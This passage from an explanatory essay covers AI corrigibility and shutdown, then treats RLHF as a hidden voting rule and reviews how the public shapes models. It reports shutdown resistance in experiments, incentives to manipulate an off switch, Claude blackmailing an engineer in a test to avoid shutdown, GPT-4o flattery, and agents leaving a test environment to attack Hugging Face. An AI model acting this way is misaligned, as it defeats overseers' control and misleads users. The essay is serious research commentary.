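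Astral Codex Ten concludes that the dispute depends on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human wants that nobody could correct. Carey gives a good reason to think it could. Reasoning about every possible set of values would take far too much computation, so designers will have to use shortcuts, and some of those may rule out people's actual values. Russell's 99.9 per cent figure doesn't remove this worry, because it measures the error by how much value people lose, which designers can't check in advance. Deference based on uncertainty is least reliable when designers have made a mistake they don't know about, which is also when an off switch is most useful.

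There may also be no single correct goal to learn. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that assistance games assume each person has a true utility function, a consistent way to score all outcomes. If some of a person's values can't be measured on a common scale, no such function exists. Dana, who asks for news but watches videos, is a mild example of someone with such values.

The method is also hard to apply to today's systems. Astral Codex Ten notes that developers train them by rewarding good results, and nobody knows how to train a system this way to be uncertain about a person's goals. Russell replied that future systems might combine this training with more programmable methods.

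### Making deference a goal in itself

Developers could instead try to build an AI that accepts correction whether or not it thinks the correction is wise. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. It should let them change it or switch it off, and not deceive or manipulate them. It should also repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and make sure any new systems it builds are corrigible too.

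They had already doubted that uncertainty would be enough to keep an AI deferring to people. An AI told to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would study people's reactions to find out. But it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

But deference is also hard to specify as a goal. Suppose an AI earns points for its normal work, or for shutting down if someone presses a button. If shutting down earns fewer points than working, the AI has a reason to keep people from pressing the button. If shutting down earns more, it has a reason to get them to press it, perhaps by frightening them.

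A proposed solution called utility indifference compensates the AI so that it always expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues show that this can give the AI a reason to have itself shut down after bad luck. Suppose the AI gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it arranges for someone to press the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button goes unpressed only after heads, which is worth 10. The compensation then makes tails worth 10 as well, so the AI prefers this arrangement. The AI also wouldn't give up even a fraction of a point to make sure that the machines it builds obey the button.

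Newer proposals have drawbacks too. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) discusses agents that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained to have no preference about how long they keep running. In simple grid games, these agents collect nearly as many coins as possible in whatever time they have, but they choose at random between short and long games, even when the long game offers far more coins. Thorstad thinks this gives up a lot of usefulness for safety, since an assistant often needs more time to finish something worthwhile.

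Thorstad also doubts that the problem is as hard as theorists believe. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that, under certain assumptions, an agent that expects to do better by staying on will try to prevent its shutdown. Thorstad answers that a request to stop changes what the agent should expect, because an urgent human request is evidence that carrying on could be catastrophic. An agent that cares about people's wishes has a further reason to comply. A dog, for example, may prefer to eat something disgusting and still drop it when told to.

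This is a fair criticism of the theorem, but it again relies on the off-switch game's assumptions that the agent cares about what people want and understands the request as a warning. Carey's faulty AI does not treat the same request as a reason to stop. Thorstad grants that an AI might be too confused or indifferent to respond, but says that those who predict this still need to argue for it.

Experiments support neither side strongly. Thorstad describes a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that continuing would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models resisted shutdown 88 to 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When researchers at Google DeepMind made the instructions clearer,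 the resistance disappeared in all three models they tested.

Clear instructions therefore matter a lot, and some developers already include rules about accepting correction in their training documents. But none of these tasks involved serious harm, and the three most capable models were all from 2025. Thorstad also argues that AI systems apply what they learn to new situations, just as someone who wouldn't steal a garden snake wouldn't steal an albino one either. But a month after his paper, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, so we can't assume that AI systems will show that kind of restraint.

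### Who holds the switch?

Even an AI that defers perfectly gives influence only to the people it defers to. In Soares and colleagues' work, those people are the programmers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model one person and leave to later work the cases of a second person or a group with competing goals.

Suppose an action is worth +10 to the operator and −1 to each of 100 other people. If the AI serves only the operator, it asks her, she approves, and the others lose 100 between them. If it serves all 101 people, the total is −90, so her approval is a mistake by its standards. An AI that expects such mistakes has less reason to wait for her decision, so the off-switch argument for deferring to any one person weakens as the AI cares more about everyone. An AI with a built-in habit of deference would obey her anyway.

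The other 100 people could gain influence if the operator had to answer to them, for example through a court or an elected body. Without such accountability, a more corrigible AI gives more power to whoever controls it, which is also why obedient AI could make coups easier.

Even with the switch, the operator can only approve or block what the AI proposes. She can't choose an option it never offers. The calculation also treats her wants as fixed, but an AI that could change them might get her approval that way.

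Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the person in their game could stand for humanity. But humanity can press a switch only if it has a way to turn billions of conflicting preferences into one decision.

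## How does training combine the preferences of people who disagree?

Developers already combine conflicting preferences into one decision, on a small scale, whenever they train a model on human ratings. Coherent extrapolated volition deals with disagreement by predicting what people would want after long reflection, but reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has to use the ratings they give now. If some raters like blunt answers and others like gentle ones, the same model has to answer both groups. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard method treats such disagreement as random error around one shared standard. The method still favours some responses over others, so it works as a voting rule even though nobody chose it as one.

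### From comparisons to scores

Suppose a rater compares two responses, y and z. The reward model gives them the scores r(y) and r(z), and predicts her choice from the difference. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(y ≻ z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

P(y ≻ z) is the predicted chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers y to z, and the function σ converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50 per cent, a 1-point lead for y gives 73 per cent, and a 3-point lead gives 95 per cent.

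Training looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which means making this total as small as possible:

loss = Σ log(1 + exp(−(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻))))

The sum covers every recorded comparison. In each one, y⁺ is the response the rater chose and y⁻ is the one she rejected. If the reward model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, that comparison adds 0.13 to the loss. If it scores the chosen response 2 points below, the comparison adds 2.13.

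The developer then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores, while limiting how much it changes. For a single prompt, the aim is to maximise

E[r(y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the set of probabilities with which the model gives each response, and π₀ is the same set before this stage of training. E[r(y)] is the average score of the responses that π produces. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π₀:

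KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π₀(y))

It is zero if nothing has changed. The developer picks λ, and a larger λ keeps the model closer to where it started. The best solution multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that grows with its score:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / λ)

Depending on the choice of λ, a trained model can give the majority's preferred response almost every time, even when the majority is narrow. Suppose 55 per cent of raters prefer response A to response B, and the model gave the two equally often before training. The fitted scores differ by only 0.2. If λ is 0.1, the trained model gives A 88 per cent of the time, and if λ is 0.05, it gives A 98 per cent of the time. Researchers call this narrowing of the model's responses "preference collapse".

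### The hidden voting rule

With more than two possible responses, a response's score also depends on which alternatives it is compared with. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters disagree, the reward model ranks responses by their Borda score. A response's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to an alternative drawn at random from the candidates. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed a similar rule for elections in the eighteenth century. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give every response any score.

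The proof is short. The loss is smallest when, for every response y,

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Borda(y)

The left-hand side is how often the reward model predicts that y will win, and the right-hand side is how often y really wins. If the prediction is too low, raising r(y) reduces the loss. Since the left-hand side goes up whenever r(y) does, a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. According to Halpern and colleagues, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo found this equation in a 1929 paper on ranking tournament players.

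Suppose 55 of 100 people rank response A over B over C, and the other 45 rank B over C over A. If A and B are the only responses, A wins by 55 to 45. The table shows what happens when the developer adds C and raters compare every pair equally often. Each number is the percentage of people who prefer the response in that row.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
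| A | – | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| B | 45 | – | 100 | 72.5 |
| C | 45 | 0 | – | 22.5 |

B now wins, although most people rank A first and nobody's preferences have changed. B gains because everyone prefers it to C. The fitted scores put B about half a point above A, so the reward model predicts that 63 per cent of people prefer B to A, when only 45 per cent do.

Whoever picks the candidate responses can therefore decide the outcome. If A and B are equally common among the candidates, B overtakes A once C makes up more than a tenth of them. The candidates usually come from a language model, so the result can depend on how often that model produces something like C.

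A step that looks like data cleaning can reverse the result again. Many developers ask several people about each pair of responses, then keep only the majority's answer and discard the size of the majority. Halpern and colleagues note that this replaces Borda with another voting rule, Copeland, which counts how many head-to-head contests each response wins. A beats both B and C by 55 to 45, so it wins two contests, B wins one, and C wins none. The developer has chosen A over B, perhaps without realizing that discarding the margins affects which response wins.

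Neither result is obviously wrong. B is everyone's first or second choice, while 45 people rank A last. Borda tends to favour compromises like this, which is a good reason to use it when the same response has to serve everyone. But it can also favour a bland response over a distinctive one that many people love and many others hate.

### Three ways the result can go wrong

Borda scores are sensitive to near-duplicates. Suppose the candidates include nine slightly reworded versions of A instead of one, and people are evenly split between any two versions. Each version of A then scores 51 and B scores 50.5, so A wins again. Language models often produce many paraphrases of one answer, so this could easily happen by accident. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues proposed giving each response less weight if many others resemble it. Somebody still has to choose how to measure similarity, and that choice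 can change the weights.

The Borda theorem also assumes that the reward model can score each response separately. A real reward model uses the same internal numbers to score every response, so changing one score changes others. In an extreme case, the reward model can score responses only by length. Suppose everyone prefers a 1,000-word answer to shorter ones, but also prefers a 100-word answer to a 200-word one. The best fit is to reward length, which puts the 200-word answer above the 100-word one. This violates unanimity, the weak requirement that the locked thermostat also failed. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that the same failure can occur when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, and later work extended the result to more flexible reward models. Halpern and colleagues don't expect perfect agreement to be common in practice, but they regard the result as a warning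 because every standard voting rule respects unanimity.

The third weakness is that a comparison records which response someone prefers but not how strongly. In the example of the 100 people, suppose each person values each response on a scale from 0 to 1. The 45 value B at 1, C at 0.5 and A at 0. The 55 value A at 1 and C at 0. If the 55 value B at 0.9, then B is worth 94.5 in total and A is worth 55. If they value B at 0.1, then B is worth 50.5, which is less than A's 55. The comparisons are identical in both cases if people always mark the response they like more.

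Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80 per cent of users lose 0.05 each from seeing the information and 20 per cent gain 1 each, the average gain from including it is 0.16. But four out of five comparisons favour leaving it out, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less.

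Collecting slightly more information from each person would help. If each person answers only one comparison, an indifferent population can look exactly like one split into two halves with strong, opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough to tell such populations apart under fairly mild conditions. Response time may also show how strongly a person feels.

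### How much can be lost?

Social choice theorists measure this kind of loss by distortion. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define it for a training method as

distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility that the method achieves

in the worst case, where utility is what a response is worth to a person, again from 0 to 1. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, and a distortion of 3 means that people could have been three times as well off on average.

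They assume that people choose less reliably when little is at stake, as in the model of Dana's evenings. A person prefers y to z with probability σ(β · (u(y) − u(z))), where u is her utility and β is how reliably she picks what she values. If β is 5, she picks the option she values more 99 per cent of the time when the utilities differ by 1, and 62 per cent of the time when they differ by 0.1. How often she makes mistakes is therefore some evidence of how much she cares.

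One comparison from each person isn't enough to reliably identify the response with the highest average value. Suppose a fifth of people value one special response at 1 and every other response at 0, while the rest value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The minority nearly always picks the special response, and the majority often picks it by mistake. If β, which sets how reliably people pick the response they value more, is 5, the special response wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. The other responses also win half of theirs, so the data don't show which one is special, even though it is worth 0.2 on average and the others 0.08. Any method that gets one comparison from each person must therefore guess. If there are many responses, it will almost always choose one of the others, when the special response is worth about 2.5 times as much.

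The general limit is (β/2) · (1 + e⁻ᵝ) / (1 − e⁻ᵝ), which is close to β/2 when β is large. Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and Nash learning with this limit. DPO trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but in their analysis it gives the same results as RLHF. In Nash learning, two versions of the model compete to produce the response that people prefer.

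| Method | Distortion if the model can change freely | Distortion if it must stay close to the original |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | At least about β, at most of order β² | Can grow exponentially with β, or without limit if the compared pairs are chosen in a correlated way |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Best possible with one comparison per person | About β/2 | About β/2 |

The exponential case also depends on which responses the raters see. Suppose most people love response c, slightly like a, and don't care for b, while a tiny minority wants only b. Nearly all the comparisons are against c. The majority almost always picks c over either alternative, but the minority reliably picks b over c, so b can win slightly more often against c than a does and get a higher score. If the original model almost never says c, a trained model that must stay close to it is limited mostly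 to a and b. RLHF then favors b because of its higher score, even though only the tiny minority wants it.

These are worst cases, and this one requires the responses that raters compare to differ greatly from those the model normally gives. Gölz and colleagues don't establish how bad the worst case is when the two match. They also warn that the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena ranks AI models with the same formula, so its top model might be much less useful to the average visitor than one ranked below it.

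Nash learning avoids scores altogether. It looks for a policy π, meaning a set of response probabilities, that does as well as possible against its strongest rival π′:

choose π to maximise the minimum over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that people prefer a response from π to one from π′. If one response beats every other by a majority, the model always gives it. Otherwise, the model mixes several. Among the 100 people, A beats both rivals, so Nash learning gives A every time and 45 people always get the response they like least. Its guarantee covers the average across everyone, so a large minority can still do badly.

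A developer that knows something about its users can serve disagreeing groups better. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) let the model give different groups different mixtures of responses, and proved that each group then gets the best possible guarantee, even if the groups overlap. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. Distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. The developer has to name the groups in advance, so a minority it leaves out gets no guarantee of its own.

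### Whom each rule favours

A developer who knew how much everyone cared would still have to decide how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. The table applies several rules to the 100 people, assuming that the 55 value B at only 0.1. The last two columns show how well each group does on average.

| Rule | What the model gives | The 55 | The 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority contests, or Nash learning | Always A | 1 | 0 |
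| Borda, if the model always gives the top-scoring response | Always B | 0.1 | 1 |
| Highest total | Always A | 1 | 0 |
| Highest total, with nobody below 0.4 | A 60% of the time, B 40% | 0.64 | 0.4 |
| Highest product | A and B equally often | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| A randomly chosen person decides each time | A 55% of the time, B 45% | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Two models | A for the 55, B for the 45 | 1 | 1 |

Adding up everyone's welfare favours people who care strongly, and it can sacrifice a minority completely if the majority gains enough. It also gives people a reason to exaggerate how much they care, because nobody else can check this directly.

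A rule known as Nash welfare multiplies people's welfare instead of adding it, which protects those who would otherwise get very little. If anyone gets nothing, the product is zero. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half of them and 1 to the other half. The totals are equal, but the first response has the higher product.

The product rule comes from John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining, in which each side counts only its gain over what it would have without a deal. Suppose two people are dividing $100, and if they fail to agree, one gets nothing and the other gets $60. The product of their gains is highest when the first gets $20 and the second gets $80. Nash bargaining therefore gives more to whoever would do better without a deal. If people bargained this way with a superintelligence that could get nearly everything without them, they would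 end up with very little. A developer who wants to protect people without leverage would have to measure everyone's gains from the same starting point, regardless of what each could get alone.

Letting a randomly chosen person decide each time is one way to achieve proportionality, the remedy described earlier for people who are always outvoted. On average, the 45 get their favourite in 45 per cent of cases, and everyone has the same chance of deciding. But a compromise can win only if it is somebody's first choice. If all 100 people ranked some response D a close second, this rule would never choose it.

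Training several models avoids the conflict when people can each have their own, as with advice about films. Developers can group raters by their answers and train a reward model for each group, or look for a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the public's. The system can then show several answers, let the user pick a model, or choose one at random. Halpern and colleagues warn that fitting a model to each user may reinforce what that user already believes. Separate models also can't settle a shared decision, such as which patient should receive a particular kidney.

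### What the impossibility theorems rule out

None of these rules is best in every respect, and two famous theorems explain part of the reason. Kenneth Arrow's theorem, from 1951, concerns rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. It sets three conditions:

- The rule must produce a consistent ranking whatever people's own rankings are.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking must agree.
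- The group's ranking of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that the only rules that meet all three are dictatorships, in which the group ranking always follows one particular person.

Borda breaks the last condition, since adding C reversed the order of A and B. Majority contests meet the last two but can fail the first. Suppose a third of people rank A over B over C, a third rank B over C over A, and a third rank C over A over B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle even though each person's are consistent. In this case, Nash learning gives each option a third of the time.

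Arrow's theorem is consistent with people's preferences influencing a decision, and with some rules being better than others. It doesn't apply when there are only two options, when people can report how strongly they feel on a comparable scale, or when their preferences follow a pattern that prevents majorities from preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. An AI system's designer therefore has to give up one of the theorem's conditions or find a setting where they don't conflict.

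In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) state the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem for voting rules that don't use chance and can produce at least three different winners. Under any such rule, unless one person always decides, somebody will sometimes get a better result by misreporting her preferences. An and Du add that this also applies to a voting rule that a neural network learns from data.

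RLHF can have the same weakness. In the Borda example, the 55 people who want A could pretend to prefer C to B. Once 35 of them do this, A and B are tied, and one more false answer makes A the winner. But if all 55 do it, the other 45 can respond by marking C above B too. C then wins, and the 55 get the response they like least. A single rater rarely knows enough about everyone else's answers to gain by lying, but an organised group might.

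The theorem also doesn't rule out every method of combining preferences honestly. The median limit on a hiring program's bias, described earlier, gives nobody a reason to exaggerate, because everyone wants the limit as close as possible to her own ideal figure. Letting a randomly chosen person decide also encourages honesty, because each person's answer matters only if she is chosen, and then she does best by naming her real favourite.

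According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026), RLHF can come close to this. In their model, each question has two possible answers, and the AI gives each one with a probability that depends on its score. The average effect on everyone is the same as if the AI asked a randomly chosen rater each time, and raters who never make mistakes have no reason to lie. This doesn't contradict the example above, which had three candidates and an AI that always gave the highest-scoring one.

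### Tests on real choices

Wojtowicz and colleagues also compared several rules on real data. People had chosen which of two patients should get a kidney, which charity should get donated food, which of two chatbot responses was better, and whom a car should spare in a trolley problem. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much each person cared about features such as a patient's years of waiting. They measured each person's welfare relative to an AI that picks between the two options at random, so a negative result means the person would have been better off with the random choice.

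The table shows how much average welfare was lost, compared with the highest possible total, when a randomly chosen person decided. The last column shows how often the estimated preferences correctly predicted choices that the researchers had held back.

| Decision | Welfare lost | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 87.8% |
| Chatbot responses | 26.0% | 74.5% |
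| Food donations | 31.0% | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 60.1% |

The loss has no upper limit in theory, because a few people may care enormously about something that everyone else mildly opposes. None of the four cases showed that pattern, and the loss was smallest in the cases with the largest majorities. People who judged kidney patients or food charities mostly agreed about which features were good and disagreed about how much each one mattered, while people who judged chatbots or trolley problems often wanted opposite things.

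The trolley figure is the least reliable, because the estimated preferences predicted people's choices only slightly better than a coin toss. All four figures also depend on estimating how much someone cares from how consistently she chooses. A careless rater with strong feelings would therefore seem to care little, and the rule with the highest total would give her too little weight.

Among the 2,387 people who compared chatbot responses, some fared worse than they would have under a coin toss, whether the method was RLHF, maximizing total welfare, or letting a random person decide. Guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of welfare removed the worst results, but the higher the minimum, the more average welfare fell. Most of that loss came from protecting a few people whose preferences conflicted with nearly everyone else's.

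Wojtowicz and colleagues don't say who should set the minimum or decide how much weight each person gets. In ordinary RLHF, the developer already decides much of this when it recruits the raters, because anyone it doesn't recruit has a weight of zero.

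## How do ordinary people shape AI models today?

Few people have been paid to rate a chatbot's answers, but far more have written something online that a developer later used for training, pressed a thumbs-up button under an answer, or complained when a company changed a model they liked. A few thousand have also helped developers draft rules.

### The text people write

Pretraining text includes a lot of writing about AI, from science fiction to research papers on how AI systems might deceive their makers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this writing affects how a model behaves. They trained small language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) each, varying only the text about AI.

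The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For a second, they removed documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent machines as sinister, about 9 per cent of the pretraining data. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of extra documents, which other AI models had written in the style of news articles, research papers and stories. In one model's extra documents, AI systems in high-stakes situations did something harmful, such as avoiding shutdown. In the other's, they considered doing so but behaved well.

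Each model then answered thousands of two-choice questions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developer's goals or, secretly, to its own. The table shows how often each model picked the harmful answer.

| Training text | Questions like those in the extra documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
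| Extra text about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The model trained on ordinary text did only a little better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. It did worse than the model trained on almost no text about AI, so what people had written about AI affected its choices. Hardly any of those people can have intended this. Someone who publishes a warning that AI systems may resist shutdown presumably hopes they won't. If her warning makes resistance slightly more likely, she would have done better to say nothing, as in the no-show paradox.

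She can't rely on the effect going in that direction. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training on example conversations and pairs of better and worse answers. Afterwards, the model that had read extra stories of bad behaviour chose the harmful answer less often than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has a clear idea of it.

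The good examples had a more lasting effect. After the later training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose training text included them picked the harmful answer 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the examples only at the end of pretraining worked almost as well, although they then made up less than a thousandth of all the text. Average scores on general ability tests fell by two to four percentage points as a result.

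These models are far smaller than the ones people use, and choosing between two written answers isn't the same as acting. But Anthropic found something similar in its commercial models. It reported in 2025 that Claude, its chatbot, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, suspect that the model saw the test as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in science fiction. They haven't shown that science fiction was the source, though the model misbehaved more in a related test when the AI in the story wasn't named Claude.

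Anthropic then trained a model on documents about its constitution and on stories about AIs that live up to it, all written by AI. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In another experiment, Anthropic trained Claude on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down temptations much like those in the tests. The rate of misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

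The public therefore has some unwitting influence on models through what it writes, but developers can outweigh millions of contributors by adding a small amount of text that praises whatever the developers choose. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding 1 per cent of chosen text changed the model's answers more than removing nearly everything people had written about AI.

### Paid raters

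A rater's influence is more direct, because she judges the model's own answers. Developers publish little about who the raters are. One of the fuller accounts is OpenAI's 2022 description of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. Of the 19 who answered a survey, most were under 35, and the largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi. OpenAI favoured applicants whose judgements on a screening test matched those of its own researchers, and it gave the people it hired written instructions on what to look for.

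Anthropic's raters for a study described below all lived in the United States and worked through the company Surge AI. They earned at least $15.50 an hour, California's minimum wage at the time.

Researchers have also measured whose opinions models express. In 2023 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues built a test called OpinionQA from American opinion surveys. They found that models trained on human feedback gave answers closer to those of liberal, well-educated and well-off Americans than models without that training did. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues gave the same test to two Anthropic models that differed only in their constitutions (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). Both matched the opinions of liberals better than those of conservatives, by about the same margin. The lean must therefore have come mainly from something the two models shared, perhaps the pretraining text, the ratings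 or the training method. Both measurements are too old to show how current models lean.

They also measure agreement, not influence. A chatbot's answers can match the views of a liberal in Oregon even though she had no part in making it.

### Users

Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and they can influence the models by rating answers, without passing a screening test. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and the new version flattered people and encouraged bad ideas. The company withdrew it within days. It said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had helped to weaken the signal that kept flattery in check. Before the release, some expert testers had felt the new version was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a trial had liked it. The company later called that the wrong decision.

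The users who rated ChatGPT's answers influenced the model, but many of them disliked the result. Each rating recorded whether someone liked one answer. Nobody had asked users whether ChatGPT should flatter everyone, and many complained when they saw that it did. Dana might well press thumbs-up when a chatbot calls her business plan brilliant, but still want a chatbot that would tell her if it weren't.

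Complaints worked again that August, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users protested, including some who treated the old model as a friend. Within about a day, the company said paying subscribers could have it back. These users had some leverage because they could cancel their subscriptions and take their complaints to the press.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had several hundred million users, so that was still hundreds of thousands of people. Some of them protested again, but this time the company went ahead. A developer can accept losing a small group of customers, however strongly they feel, and it alone decides whether a model stays available.

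### A constitution written by 1,000 Americans

A developer can learn from clicks and complaints that people are unhappy, but not what rule they would prefer. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked people directly. Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They left out people who had never heard of generative AI, because earlier trials with such people had produced unusable answers.

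The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They could agree, disagree or pass, and had to cast 30 votes before contributing a statement. The researchers began with 21 example statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes.

The researchers cut the list to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything off-topic. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a constitution couldn't give the model a way to do so. The reason was practical, but the removal shows how much depends on the organisers, since participants who cared about that rule never learned how many others wanted it.

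Polis sorts voters into groups with similar opinions, and here it found two. The researchers gave each statement s a score called group-aware consensus, which multiplies together the share of each group g that agrees with it:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) · P(agree | group B, s)

The score multiplies the shares of each group that agree with a statement, so if 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other agree, the score is 0.72. Multiplying protects the smaller group, much as the Nash welfare rule does. Suppose group A has 80 per cent of the voters, and 95 per cent of group A agree with a statement but 40 per cent of group B do. The statement has the support of 84 per cent of all voters but scores 0.38.

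Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers kept the public's 95 highest-scoring ideas, those that scored about 0.723 or higher. They merged overlapping statements and turned the list into instructions for choosing between two answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on being balanced and objective, and on serving people with disabilities. Anthropic's constitution, which drew on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, focused more on what a model should avoid. Participants agreed on most points, perhaps partly because general statements are easy to agree with.

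The researchers then trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the random numbers used in training. This is close to an ideal test of influence, because any difference between the models should come from the constitutions.

| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
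| Helpfulness score from raters | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness score from raters | 0 | 22 |
| Social bias | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

The two models were about equally able and helpful. Raters found the one with Anthropic's constitution slightly more harmless. The gap of 22 points means they would prefer it about 53 per cent of the time, and the difference was barely statistically significant. The model with the public's constitution relied less on stereotypes about age, disability, nationality, religion and five other characteristics, with a relatively large improvement for disability.

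The models also handled some questions differently. When asked if the moon landing was faked, the model with the public's constitution explained at length why scientists think it was real, and the other declined to answer. Oddly, the public's model reflected the political opinions of every group of Americans slightly less well than the other did. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give political opinions, which is consistent with the public's request for objectivity.

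The participants did influence a model, but Huang and colleagues couldn't directly measure how well either model followed its constitution. When two principles conflicted, they left the model to prioritize them. The public's model was an experiment, and Anthropic didn't release it in place of Claude. The one clear effect on a product came in 2024, when Anthropic added a principle on disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models and credited it to this research.

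### OpenAI's survey in 19 countries

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a different method. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States, and had them judge examples instead of voting on general principles. Each participant read 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking.

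OpenAI also had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's equivalent of a constitution. The participants' rankings matched the model's about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent is weak evidence that the public supports the rules. Participants never read the Model Spec, and many of its rules are so vague that another AI model could have ranked the answers differently. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had learned from human preferences during training, so it might have agreed with people even if the Model Spec had said something else. OpenAI also chose the prompts and the answers, and the choice of answers can affect which one wins, as the earlier example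 of responses A, B and C showed.

OpenAI looked for rule changes that would reduce the disagreements. In one method, an AI model proposed changes and checked whether they brought the ranking closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the participants' explanations and drafted the changes herself. She noticed, for instance, that people wanted ChatGPT to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the AI model had missed. Nobody then asked the participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant.

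OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or practicality. Reviewers considered questions that a person ranking four answers has no reason to think about, such as whether a more permissive rule would help someone manipulate voters on a large scale. Similarly, participants who favoured allowing erotica hadn't been asked to weigh it against children's safety. OpenAI also said it is less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in its hierarchy, and least likely to change those that nobody outside the company can override. The public therefore had the most influence over rules that users can often change for themselves.

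OpenAI promised that the adopted changes would appear in the next Model Spec. Seven months later, its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reported that many changes since 2024 had come from public feedback, including deliberate efforts to gather "democratic inputs", but didn't trace particular rules to the survey. It said the company was still investing in collective alignment but set no date for asking the public again. Anthropic didn't commit to a second vote as part of its experiment either. In both cases, the people consulted had influence only because a developer chose to ask them that year.

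### Who writes the rules now

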